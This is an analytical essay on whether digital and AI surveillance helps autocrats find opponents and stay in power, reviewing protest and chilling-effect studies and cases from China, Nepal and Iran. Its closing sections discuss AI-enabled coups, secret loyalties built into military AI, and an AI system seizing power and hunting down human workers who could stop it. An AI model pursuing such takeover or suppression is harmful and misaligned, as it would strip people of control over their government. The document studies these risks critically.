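The study measures access to the internet, not surveillance, so it assumes that the regime was watching people who were online. Other differences between places could produce the same pattern. For example, heavy shelling kills people indiscriminately and can also destroy telephone lines. The data also don't show whether the people the regime singled out were organizers, or whether it found them through their messages, an informer or a checkpoint.

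Still, by this argument, a communications shutdown also deprives the state of information. It stops messages, but when everyone is offline, the state cannot treat a particular person's being offline as a sign of evasion.

### Protest and survival in other dictatorships

China and Syria are both unusual, so digital repression may have different effects elsewhere. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. It measures digital repression with an index based on experts' ratings of each country. Only one of the index's six components is social media monitoring. The others are social media censorship, social media shutdowns, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and the creation of state-controlled alternatives.

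When digital repression in a dictatorship rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so most regimes still faced a protest. The researchers compared each regime with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between countries, and allowed for its population, its technical capacity and how long its leader had ruled. Other things may still have changed when a government became more repressive.

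After thousands of people in Cambodia protested against a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used force against the protesters, so it is hard to know how much the digital measures contributed to the decline.

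The six components tend to rise and fall together, so the index cannot show whether monitoring matters more than the other five. A government that stops protests by shutting down the internet, for example, may not have detected any organizers.

#### More violence as well

Xu expects surveillance to reduce the need for violence, since a ruler who arrests organizers early has fewer crowds to disperse. But Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings by governments increased when digital repression did. They think digital tools help rulers identify victims, and cite Egypt, where cyberattacks on dissidents' phones led to at least 33 arrests.

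The Egyptian case is good evidence that surveillance can help a state act against known opponents, but weak evidence that it can find unknown ones, because the government had to choose whose phones to attack. The measure of violence also does not record whether victims were chosen individually. A frightened government might use every method available at once.

#### Little evidence of longer survival

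The results on regime survival matter most for the claim that detection keeps rulers in power, but they are the weakest. Some 41 dictatorships collapsed during the period, and a regime's average risk of collapse was about 3.7% a year. For regimes with more digital repression, the risk was about 1.3 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower. But this result compares different countries, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two other standard methods. Long-lived regimes may also have had more time and money to build systems for digital repression.

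Frantz and colleagues found that when a given regime increased its digital repression, the effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero and not statistically significant. With only 41 collapses in their data, they could easily have missed a modest reduction in that risk. The data also end before language models could read people's messages on a large scale, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems could do.

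A ruler who prevented every protest could still lose power in an election or a coup, although surveillance might help him guard against those too. From 2001 to 2017, protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell, up from 16% between 1946 and 2000. The share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9%, while elections became as common a cause as protests.

Surveillance could even increase dissent. In the formal model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a better-informed government to repress them more, which can create a climate of fear. But surveillance also reveals to the government how people feel about the present situation. It can give citizens an opportunity to coordinate, which can make them more willing to dissent when they have access to public information. The corrected study of communist Poland could not establish whether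 more secret police led to more protest, so it does not clearly support the model.

### Exported surveillance systems

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find this pattern in American exports of surveillance AI, or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

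Countries that import surveillance AI in years of unrest also tend to see their political institutions decline. The researchers reported in the Taipei Times (2024) that elections there became less fair, peaceful and credible. They found a similar but less certain pattern for surveillance AI from the United States, and none in mature democracies.

They do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. They think a government that wants more control both buys surveillance systems and weakens elections. This seems reasonable, since a government can rig an election without facial recognition. The study also does not measure whether the imported systems identified any opponents. Its main contribution is to show that governments buy the technology when they face unrest, as police departments within China do.

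### Why fewer campaigns succeed

Campaigns against governments are failing more often, as would be expected if surveillance had made opposition much harder. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who keeps a database of mass campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, reported in 2020 that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Because there are now many more campaigns, protests can account for a larger share of dictators' falls than before even though each campaign is less likely to succeed.

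Better surveillance is only one possible reason. Chenoweth also points out that campaigns have become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Movements rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of noncooperation that put economic pressure on a government. More of them have a violent fringe, which can frighten off supporters and give the police an excuse to use force.

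Some of these changes may come from the same technology that helps the police. Frantz and colleagues suggest that social media lets people start a protest without first building the broad organization that sustains a movement. If so, a movement may fail because it never had such an organization, not because the state found and destroyed one.

Surveillance could also have caused some of the other changes. Fear of identification might keep people away and so make campaigns smaller. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar campaigns and see whether success fell most in countries where surveillance grew most. The general decline does not show this. Armed campaigns have also become much less successful, and their decline began well before governments had digital surveillance.

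### Recent protests in China, Nepal and Iran

#### China, November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that Covid lockdown barriers had prevented residents from escaping. Within days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and many people held blank sheets of paper.

The cameras in these cities did not stop people from assembling. The protests had no known national organization that the police could have found in advance. People mostly heard about the gatherings from friends and online, and some used VPNs and foreign apps to share news of them. In this respect the protests resembled Granovetter's crowd, in which people join because others have.

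Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests, when they phoned and visited people whose phones had been nearby. Officers in Shanghai also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for VPNs and apps such as Telegram. Many people in China use a VPN to watch films, so having one is weak evidence of protesting, though somewhat stronger if the person is walking near a protest site. The police have not published how many of the people they stopped had taken part, so nobody can calculate how strong this evidence was.

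The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions in early December. The protests were probably one reason, along with the economic cost and the spread of the virus. The protesters may therefore have achieved their immediate aim even though the police identified many of them, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

*The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a University of Georgia summary of research by Anastasopoulos and Lian, presents the zero-Covid policy as a failure of AI monitoring, which caused unrest by flagging enormous numbers of people as potential risks. The health codes on people's phones caused resentment, but it is difficult to separate anger at the software from anger at the lockdowns, which would have kept people in their homes even if officials had used paper lists.

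#### Nepal and other countries, 2025

Nepal's government provoked an uprising by trying to control communication. On 4 September 2025 it ordered a block on 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities. Young people who were already angry about corruption demonstrated in Kathmandu on 8 September, and security forces killed 19 people that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, after protesters set fire to parliament and other government buildings.

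The organizers announced the demonstration publicly. After Oli lost power, thousands of people used a server on the chat platform Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government, and anyone could join, including the police. Better detection would have given the authorities little information that they could not read for themselves.

Many Nepalis used VPNs to get round the ban. It covered platforms that people used to talk to relatives working abroad, so ordinary users had a strong reason to evade it, which probably made evasion a weaker sign of organized opposition.

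Similar movements had different results elsewhere. In Morocco, a group called GenZ 212 also organized on Discord, and the government stayed in power and prosecuted hundreds of people. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts brought down the president in October 2025, after an army unit sided with the protesters. All these movements were easy to find, so detection cannot explain why some governments fell and others did not. The loyalty of the armed forces seems to have been decisive in Madagascar.

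#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran has AI-driven street cameras, but its security services still seem to have relied heavily on people reporting one another. During the war with Israel in June 2025, police arrested as many as 21,000 "suspects", according to a police spokesman, who attributed the arrests to an increase in calls from the public. The count is his own and does not show how many of the suspects had done anything.

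The uprising that followed began openly in late December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their businesses because the currency had collapsed. Protests spread from there to the rest of the country. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, publicly called on people to come out at a set time on 8 and 9 January. Because his call was public, the authorities knew about the protests planned for those days, but they were still unable to prevent them.

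On 8 January, the Iranian authorities cut off the internet almost completely. The mass killing that followed fits Gohdes's argument that governments use more indiscriminate violence when they restrict access. Her later book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, also covers Iran. According to a review by abuaardvark, it argues that rulers shut down the internet when protests threaten to get out of hand, but lose valuable information about their opponents and may then lash out at all of them.

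Evidence from one country cannot establish that the shutdown caused the indiscriminate killing. The authorities may have already decided to shoot, then cut the internet to hide the killing. Either way, they gave up much of their digital surveillance when the threat to them was greatest. They could still use camera footage and older phone records to look for participants later, but by then they had regained control of the streets by force.

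## Surveys and experiments on how watched people behave

Evading surveillance is a stronger or weaker sign of organizing depending on how both organizers and ordinary people react to being watched. Organizers who quit out of fear leave nothing to detect, and those who continue can hide only among other people who evade surveillance. Researchers can learn little about these reactions from counts of protests and arrests, so they have used web traffic, interviews and experiments.

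Fear can make organizers either harder or easier to find. In the earlier example of a country of 10 million people, 60% of the 1,000 organizers and 1% of everyone else evaded surveillance. If fear makes half of the organizers give up, organizers fall from 0.6% to 0.3% of evaders. But if fear also reduces evasion among everyone else to 0.1%, the organizers' share rises to 2.9%. The ruler benefits either way, because he faces half as many organizers.

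### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney chose 48 English-language articles on subjects such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, using a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Readers opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

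Average monthly views of the 48 articles on terrorism were about 19% lower after the revelations of June 2013 than before. Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after, to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. He excluded the article on Hamas from this analysis because fighting in Gaza had caused huge spikes in its readership. Views of the other 47 articles dropped at once by just under 25%, and a slow monthly rise turned into a slow decline. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by 15% at the same time, so only about ten percentage points of the drop were specific to the articles on terrorism.

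Other studies that Penney reviewed found smaller or briefer effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and Tor use, and found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the revelations but soon returned to their old habits.

Penney's findings became evidence in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent foundation against the NSA. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to review them. In the *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest readership before May 2013, and that total views of the 47 articles peaked in April. He also added data up to November 2018 and found no long-term decline.

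Penney answered in the *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) that the overall trend matters more than the peaks of individual articles. He had asked 415 internet users how sensitive each topic was. The four articles they rated most sensitive, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, all lost readers abruptly in June.

But all four concern explosives, which had been in the news that spring. Bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, and two days later ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer plant in Texas. The article on ammonium nitrate had 138,363 views in April, almost three times the average for March and May. Penney found the same pattern after replacing the April figure with that average, but the news may have raised readership in May as well. Interest would probably have faded by summer even without Snowden's disclosures. The study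 is therefore reasonable evidence of a modest, temporary chilling effect but weak evidence of a lasting one.

Even a lasting fall in page views would not show that anyone had given up organizing, since most people who read about car bombs in an encyclopedia are presumably just curious. Page views also don't measure evasion that might interest a watcher, such as using Tor or a VPN. Readers who use these tools still add to the count, so a fall reflects only people who stayed away.

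### Voicing an unpopular opinion

An experiment with 255 American adults in January 2015 tested whether surveillance stops people from expressing political views. A randomly chosen 121 of them saw a reminder that the NSA monitors what individual citizens do online. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post on the subject.

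The reminder alone made no clear difference, even among people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. An effect appeared only when the analysis also accounted for whether people thought surveillance was justified. Those who had seen the reminder and accepted surveillance as necessary were less willing to speak up when they believed they were in the minority.

If this result is right, surveillance may do more to silence people who trust the government than people who might organize against it. But the result depends on dividing a small sample in three ways at once. And about half the participants read the reminder before answering the questions about whether surveillance was justified, which may have changed their answers.

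In a 2003 American survey, by contrast, among people with minority views, those who believed the government was monitoring the internet were more politically active online. This may only mean that activists are quicker to suspect surveillance.

### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including members of opposition parties, human rights defenders and journalists. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected that they had.

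Most of those quoted had changed how they worked rather than stopped. A Ugandan who used to criticize the government plainly on television now spoke "in parables", partly because station owners were afraid. A Zimbabwean with a public profile said that about a third of what they tweeted came from people afraid to post it themselves. Monitoring those people's own accounts would reveal nothing, although metadata might show that they had been in contact with the person who posted for them.

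Organizing suffered more than speech. One Zimbabwean activist had replaced large demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends, because a wider circle might expose the main organizers. Outsiders also avoided contact with activists. A Ugandan participant said that even embassies limited contact with people they thought were under surveillance. Murray and colleagues cite a similar case in Britain, where people who had let anti-fracking protesters camp on their land withdrew support after the police contacted them. Surveillance can thus cut a group off from potential supporters even when the police have known about it for years.

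Some of the activists' precautions could give them away. One activist frequently changed phone numbers, a habit that the NSA in Pakistan and officials in Xinjiang treated as suspicious. Another considered phones too insecure for organizing, and a gap in phone records might also stand out. Careful wording and one-to-one meetings probably leave much weaker traces.

The interviews do not show what share of organizers evade surveillance or how many have given up. Murray and colleagues looked for themes and did not count how often each behaviour occurred. They also chose people who were still trying to hold their governments to account, so the sample excluded anyone who had left politics out of fear. Such people might be a small minority of potential organizers or most of them.

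The fear of being watched is also hard to separate from the fear of what follows. Several Zimbabweans mentioned torture, disappearances or attacks on activists. In 2025 the campaign group Unwanted Witness reported that surveillance and spyware were intimidating activists in seven African countries, including these two. The report relied on case studies, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is either.

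Suspected informers were a major cause of the mistrust that Murray and colleagues describe. Software that reads messages might damage friendships less than informers do, because members would have no reason to suspect one another of betrayal. But they might still avoid a loyal friend whose phone they thought was compromised.

### Who uses a VPN when it is free

Making VPNs free does not seem to attract enough ordinary users for organizers to hide among. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship and recorded which foreign websites these students visited. Many students did not use the tools, and free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information.

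Some of the students were also encouraged for four months to visit Western news sites that China blocks. They kept seeking out sensitive information after the encouragement ended. They also became more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Leaving is an alternative to organizing, so students whose views changed did not necessarily become potential organizers.

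The lasting effect of this encouragement suggests that lack of interest was a bigger obstacle than cost or fear. Students who were mainly afraid would probably have stopped visiting the sites once the encouragement ended. Fear may still have played some part, especially if students knew the researchers were recording their browsing.

The experiment also suggests that many ordinary citizens won't take even a little trouble to get around censorship, because they see no benefit in it. Chen and Yang found that students passed on only a small amount of what they learned, so the users did not draw in many others.

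### The day China blocked Instagram

Ordinary people evade censorship when it blocks something they already use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the consequences in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for bypassing censorship, an app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in one day.

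Most new Twitter users do not seem to have been looking for politics. Lantern reports that about 80% of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport. Yet within two days they were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established users. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because a tool that people install to get back to one blocked site also gives them access to all the others.

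This differs from the Beijing case mainly because the Instagram users were restoring a habit, while the students would have had to form a new one. A sudden need for news can have a similar effect. VPN downloads jumped after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, according to Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

An app's rank does not show how many people installed it, so these figures cannot be used to calculate how much weaker VPN use became as a sign of organizing. But the effect could be large. If a block raised VPN use from 60% to 70% among organizers and from 1% to 10% among everyone else, the share of VPN users who are organizers in the country of 10 million would fall from 0.6% to 0.07%. Blocking a popular app increases the number of VPN users who are not organizers, which governments try to reduce when they penalize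 VPN use.

People who started using VPNs the day Instagram was blocked provide less cover for those who already used them. If the state has kept its old connection records, it can ignore the newcomers and look only at the earlier users. Organizers who start using a VPN at the same time as the newcomers are better hidden.

Russia and Iran blocked Instagram in 2022, and Uganda blocked Facebook in 2021. These blocks gave people in all three countries an ordinary reason to use a VPN. The effect of each block depended on how many people relied on the app and whether they had a good substitute.

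### When people are afraid to answer

Surveys are likely to underestimate evasion in countries that punish it. Someone called by a pollster can't be sure that the police aren't listening, or that the caller isn't a police officer. Suppose that 30% of ordinary citizens use a VPN but a third of those users deny it. The survey will show 20% using one. If 90% of organizers use VPNs, the true likelihood ratio is 3, but a researcher who relies on the survey will calculate 4.5 and overestimate how much VPN use gives organizers away.

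People who refuse to answer cause a similar problem. If VPN users hang up more often than others, the survey will undercount them even if everyone who answers is honest. Fear also affects answers about self-censorship, because admitting to a stranger that you censor yourself suggests you have something to hide. Activists talking to researchers they trust may have the opposite incentive, since they want the world to know how much surveillance harms them.

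Researchers can reduce people's fear of admitting to a sensitive activity with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless activities and ask only how many each person has done, so nobody has to say which ones. A second group gets the same list with one sensitive item added, such as using a VPN. If the first group averages 2.0 activities and the second 2.3, about 30% of people have done the sensitive one.

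This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one activity, the 95% range is roughly nine percentage points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to show that VPN use is common, but not to measure something that 1% of people do. Surveys are therefore least informative about the kinds of evasion that expose organizers most, because those kinds are rare.

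Browsing logs and app rankings avoid the problem of dishonest answers because they record what people did. But they do not show why people did it, and they miss anyone who successfully hid their activity from whoever kept the records.

### Which kinds of evasion are common

Encrypted messaging is common wherever families use WhatsApp, which encrypts messages by default. VPNs are likely to be common where a government has blocked popular entertainment or social media. Talking in person instead of online is also ordinary. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the Snowden leak face to face, but fewer than half would post about it on Facebook or Twitter. Many may simply dislike arguing online.

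Other kinds of evasion probably remain rare because they are inconvenient and offer ordinary people little benefit. Few people want to change their phone number every few months, and Tor is slower than a normal connection. An app that spreads mainly within one movement, as ByLock did, gives its users even less cover.

The same behaviour can be common in one place and rare in another. WhatsApp is an everyday app in Uganda, but officials in Xinjiang treat it as suspicious. Common behaviour can also become distinctive when a group does it together. Many people switch off their phones in the evening, but 30 people who know one another rarely all do so at seven o'clock every Thursday.

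## Could AI surveillance entrench a ruler, human or AI?

Finding opponents does not keep a ruler in power if the army changes sides, a foreign power invades, or the ruler dies and his successor relaxes the system. Writers who think AI could entrench a ruler therefore also argue that it could do the work of the people he depends on and keep pursuing his aims after his death.

### The case for entrenchment

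In a 2008 book chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian governments have been short-lived by accident or by nature. In a 2005 summary of the chapter on the economics blog Econlib, he pointed out that Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He argued that such regimes end because they lose a war or because new leaders relax the system, partly because those leaders see that freer countries are doing better. A regime could shield its future leaders from such comparisons, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

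Caplan concluded that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, but admitted that this involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a much lower estimate, but for a regime that lasts forever.

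*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers how AI might solve the problem of succession. It argues that AI able to do almost any mental work could store a detailed description of someone's values without error and run institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years. The claim is about what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

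Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, ask how a few people could seize power in the first place, even in a democracy. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, but a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the military later buys. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

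Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how citizens could lose influence over their government without a coup, and perhaps without a dictator. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, do the work and staff the police and army. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to listen to citizens. Elections might continue while voters lose influence over important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military.

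Together, these arguments depend on AI watching everyone with few human watchers, replacing officials who might shirk, leak or defect, finding opposition groups while they are small, and making succession less dangerous.

### Watching everyone with few watchers

In a country of 10 million people, an agency on the scale of the Stasi would have about 50,000 employees and 84,000 informers. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 for each automated attempt to identify someone. At that price, reviewing the whole population once would cost $40 million, or $800 for each of the 50,000 employees. Judging whether a person is loyal is harder than matching a name to an account, but in many countries the software would cost less than the employees' wages even at ten times the price. Anthropic's account of the Chinese intelligence unit that shrank to a single office suggests that some governments already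 save labour this way.

This part of the argument has the most evidence, but that evidence is about reading and linking records. People still have to visit suspects and inform on groups that keep no records.

### Officials who shirk, leak or defect

Governments, like opposition groups, find it harder to keep a secret when more people know it. Suppose that 200 officials have to know about a planned wave of arrests and that each has an independent 1% chance of warning someone. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If software does most of the preparation and only five people have to know, the chance falls to 5%.

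Software also does not get tired of checking alerts, as officials in Xinjiang reportedly did. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes, build up their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. 80,000 Hours suggests that improved lie detection could help a regime that keeps some human staff to hire only people who truly believe in it, although this technology may never become reliable.

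#### How much defections matter

Defections by soldiers and police are among the main ways that unarmed crowds bring down governments. Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared nonviolent and armed campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In a 2017 Dawson College column, *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, Chenoweth writes that they reviewed more than 100 nonviolent campaigns and found that security-force defections greatly increased the chances of success. According to Peter Levine's notes on the book, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved such defections. Chenoweth issued an erratum to the book in 2026, so figures quoted from earlier copies may be out of date.

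Size matters partly because a large and varied movement is more likely to include people with personal ties to the security forces. Chenoweth told Terry Messman in an interview that most dictators find it extremely difficult to keep their forces obedient indefinitely while a massive nonviolent campaign continues. Campaigns have become smaller since 2010, so they may now produce fewer defections even where governments haven't automated anything.

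Defection and success are linked partly because soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that is already losing. Suppose that half of all campaigns will succeed and half will fail whatever the soldiers do, and that soldiers defect in 80% of the successful campaigns and 20% of the others. Campaigns with defections would then succeed 80% of the time and campaigns without them 20% of the time, even though no defection had changed a result. Defections probably do help campaigns succeed, since an army that refuses to shoot removes a government's last defence. In Madagascar in 2025, the president fell after an army unit sided with the protesters.

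Defections do not always give protesters what they want. Citing Egypt, Chenoweth warns in a column that when part of a regime turns against the rest, the result may be a new ruler rather than a new system.

Rulers also have older ways to prevent defections. Iran's regime used foreign militias against the uprising of January 2026, presumably because foreigners have fewer relatives in the crowd. AI could go much further by allowing machines to replace the army or police, but no government has done this. The historical record is therefore good evidence that rulers are vulnerable to defection, but not that AI can remove the vulnerability.

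### Finding groups while they are small

Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. A calculation shows why early detection could be damaging to an opposition group. Suppose a group of 5 doubles every six months. It takes two years to reach 80 members, who by then have spent a combined 450 months at risk of detection. The table shows the chance that nobody is detected before the group reaches 80.

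| Each member's monthly risk of exposure | Chance that the group reaches 80 members unexposed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 2% | About 1 in 9,000 |

A modest improvement in detection could therefore turn a country where many groups grow into one where almost none do. The calculation assumes that members face independent risks and that the state reacts to every exposure. It also does not estimate the real risk, which nobody has measured for any country.

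Sullivan's findings from Guatemala suggest that early action against opposition groups works, but the evidence that AI can find such groups is much weaker. The study of police AI in China could not show whether the police had found anyone beforehand, and there is no confirmed public case of a language model finding an organizer whom the authorities did not already know about.

Even perfect detection would not stop some uprisings, like Nepal's, because they do not depend on hidden groups. In these cases, whether a ruler stays in power depends on whether the police and army stay loyal when crowds appear.

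### Outliving the ruler

Succession matters so much to Caplan because the risk recurs. If each ruler lasts 20 years, a regime has to survive 50 successions in a thousand years. If each new leader has a 20% chance of relaxing the system, the regime's chance of surviving all 50 is about 1 in 70,000. Lowering the risk per leader to 1% raises the regime's chance of survival to 61%.

Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a later version of the 80,000 Hours profile, suggests that a regime could manage succession by encoding its ideology and objectives in a lasting AI system. AI might also ease the dilemma that Caplan describes. A regime has to educate its future leaders and scientists to keep up with its rivals, but educated people compare their country with others. If AI did the research, the regime could keep up without exposing its future leaders to the outside world.

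There is no direct evidence for any of this. There is historical evidence that successions weakened past regimes, but no AI system has ever carried on a dead ruler's policies. The heirs would also need a reason to obey the system. A new leader who can retrain it, or persuade its technicians to, has the same freedom to change course that Stalin's successors had. The proposal works only if nobody alive can alter the system, and in that case the AI is arguably the ruler.

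### Objections to the argument

Crowds remove only a minority of dictators, so a ruler who never faced another protest would still be far from permanent. Frantz and colleagues' figures for 2001 to 2017 give a sense of the distance. Dictatorships had an average risk of collapse of 3.7% a year, and protests caused 23% of the collapses. If the annual risk *r* stays constant, half of all regimes will have fallen after

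ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*) years

The table applies this formula to several cases. It assumes that preventing one kind of collapse does not make another more likely, and that elections caused the same share of collapses as protests did.

| Case | Annual risk of collapse | Years until half have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Average dictatorship, 2001–2017 | 3.7% | 18 |
| No collapses caused by protest | 2.8% | 24 |
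| Risk a third lower, as in countries with more digital repression | 2.4% | 29 |
| No collapses caused by protests, elections or coups | 1.7% | 41 |
| Even chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.07% | 1,000 |

If protests, elections and coups all stopped being threats, the typical regime would still last about four decades, roughly as long as East Germany's rulers did. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need to cut its risk of losing power to about a fiftieth of the average. This is a reason not to expect surveillance alone to entrench anyone, although even a much shorter period in which a regime could not be removed would be a disaster for the people living under it.

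Surveillance may, however, protect a ruler better from his colleagues than from crowds. His colleagues are fewer, a larger share of them are plotters, and they work in offices and on devices that he controls. As in the earlier example of a university, evasion is stronger evidence of plotting in such a group, and the ruler can dismiss innocent colleagues without much explanation. But whoever runs the system that watches them becomes a threat himself. Watching the population also doesn't stop a foreign army. Clare thinks AI could give one state a decisive military and economic advantage, but still thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world.

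Another objection is that frightened people and ambitious officials give rulers false information, and Yang found that this can also degrade a censor's software. Automation removes part of this problem, because a system that reads phone records directly does not depend on an official's summary. But it cannot recover opinions that people never express, and it might add a new distortion if the ruler keeps choosing the software whose reports please him. The Stasi's distorted reports were dangerous to East Germany's rulers because they needed at least the passive cooperation of their people. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation could make more mistakes without losing power.

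Opponents adapt to surveillance, as the developers of circumvention tools did in China. But the adaptations that hide a group best, such as having fewer contacts and trusting only old friends, also keep it small. A state can also store its records and search them years later with better software. Adaptation therefore seems more likely to help some opposition survive than to let it grow large enough to remove a ruler.

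AI could also help opponents. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, points out that rebels have gained the internet and encrypted messages. He thinks the two sides may stay in balance, but sees a credible chance of a shift towards greater control. Opponents can already run capable models on their own computers and use them to write, translate and find security flaws. But they lack the state's camera footage, phone records and bank data, so a ruler with the same software would learn more from it. The balance might be different for exiles or opponents backed by a foreign government, since the ruler cannot control which AI they use.

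A state that punishes the wrong people makes enemies. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth describes how Indonesian troops killed more than 200 nonviolent protesters in Dili, East Timor, in November 1991. A British cameraman filmed the massacre, broadcasters showed it around the world, and it became a turning point for the independence campaign. But such errors do not always bring a regime down. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan calls the Thought Police in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* implausibly efficient, because real totalitarian regimes heavily persecute even their loyal followers. Stalin persecuted his and still held power until he died. Anger threatens a ruler only when people can find others who share it and have some way to act on it. Early detection and loyal guards would remove both conditions.

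### When the ruler does not need people

A human ruler who relies on AI in place of soldiers and officials is less exposed to their disobedience but may lose power to the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power instead. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. A dictator with human guards can have one group watch another. He could try the same with AI systems from different developers, but he would probably understand them less well than he understands his generals.

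If an AI system held power, whether by this route or through the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, several of the usual ways of removing a ruler would stop working. Protesters could not win over machine guards, which would have no relatives in the crowd and no fear of prosecution. A general strike would have little effect if machines did the work, and refusing to pay taxes would have little effect if the state drew its revenue from those machines. Waiting for the ruler to die would not help, because software can be copied. The ruler would probably need upgrades, however, and each upgrade would be a kind of succession, because the new version might have different aims.

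Surveillance would do more to help the system become entrenched than to keep it entrenched, because it would matter most while the system still needed people. During that period, workers at power stations, chip factories and repair depots could stop the system by refusing to work, and a few hundred of them might be enough. The system would have a strong reason to find such a group early, and doing so would be fairly easy because it would be searching a small workforce rather than a whole population. Once machines could do these jobs too, opponents would have so little power over the system that it might not need to find them.

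An AI ruler would still face some threats. Another state or AI system could attack it, its equipment could fail in ways it had not prepared for, and copies of it might come into conflict if their aims drifted apart. People could take part in any of these events, but they would need outside help or unusual luck.

This part of the case rests on argument alone, because every state in history has needed human labour and human guards. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to recognize how important this dependence is, since nobody has seen a society without it. Their comparison with oil states supports only part of the argument. Such states need less tax from their citizens and seem less responsive to them, but they still employ human soldiers, and some of their rulers have fallen.

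Society also may not pass smoothly through the stages in between. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If job losses provoked strikes, wars or a political reaction while governments still depended on people, the process might stop or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition between companies and between countries punishes anyone who slows down. Both arguments are plausible, and no existing data can show which is right.

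### Proposed safeguards

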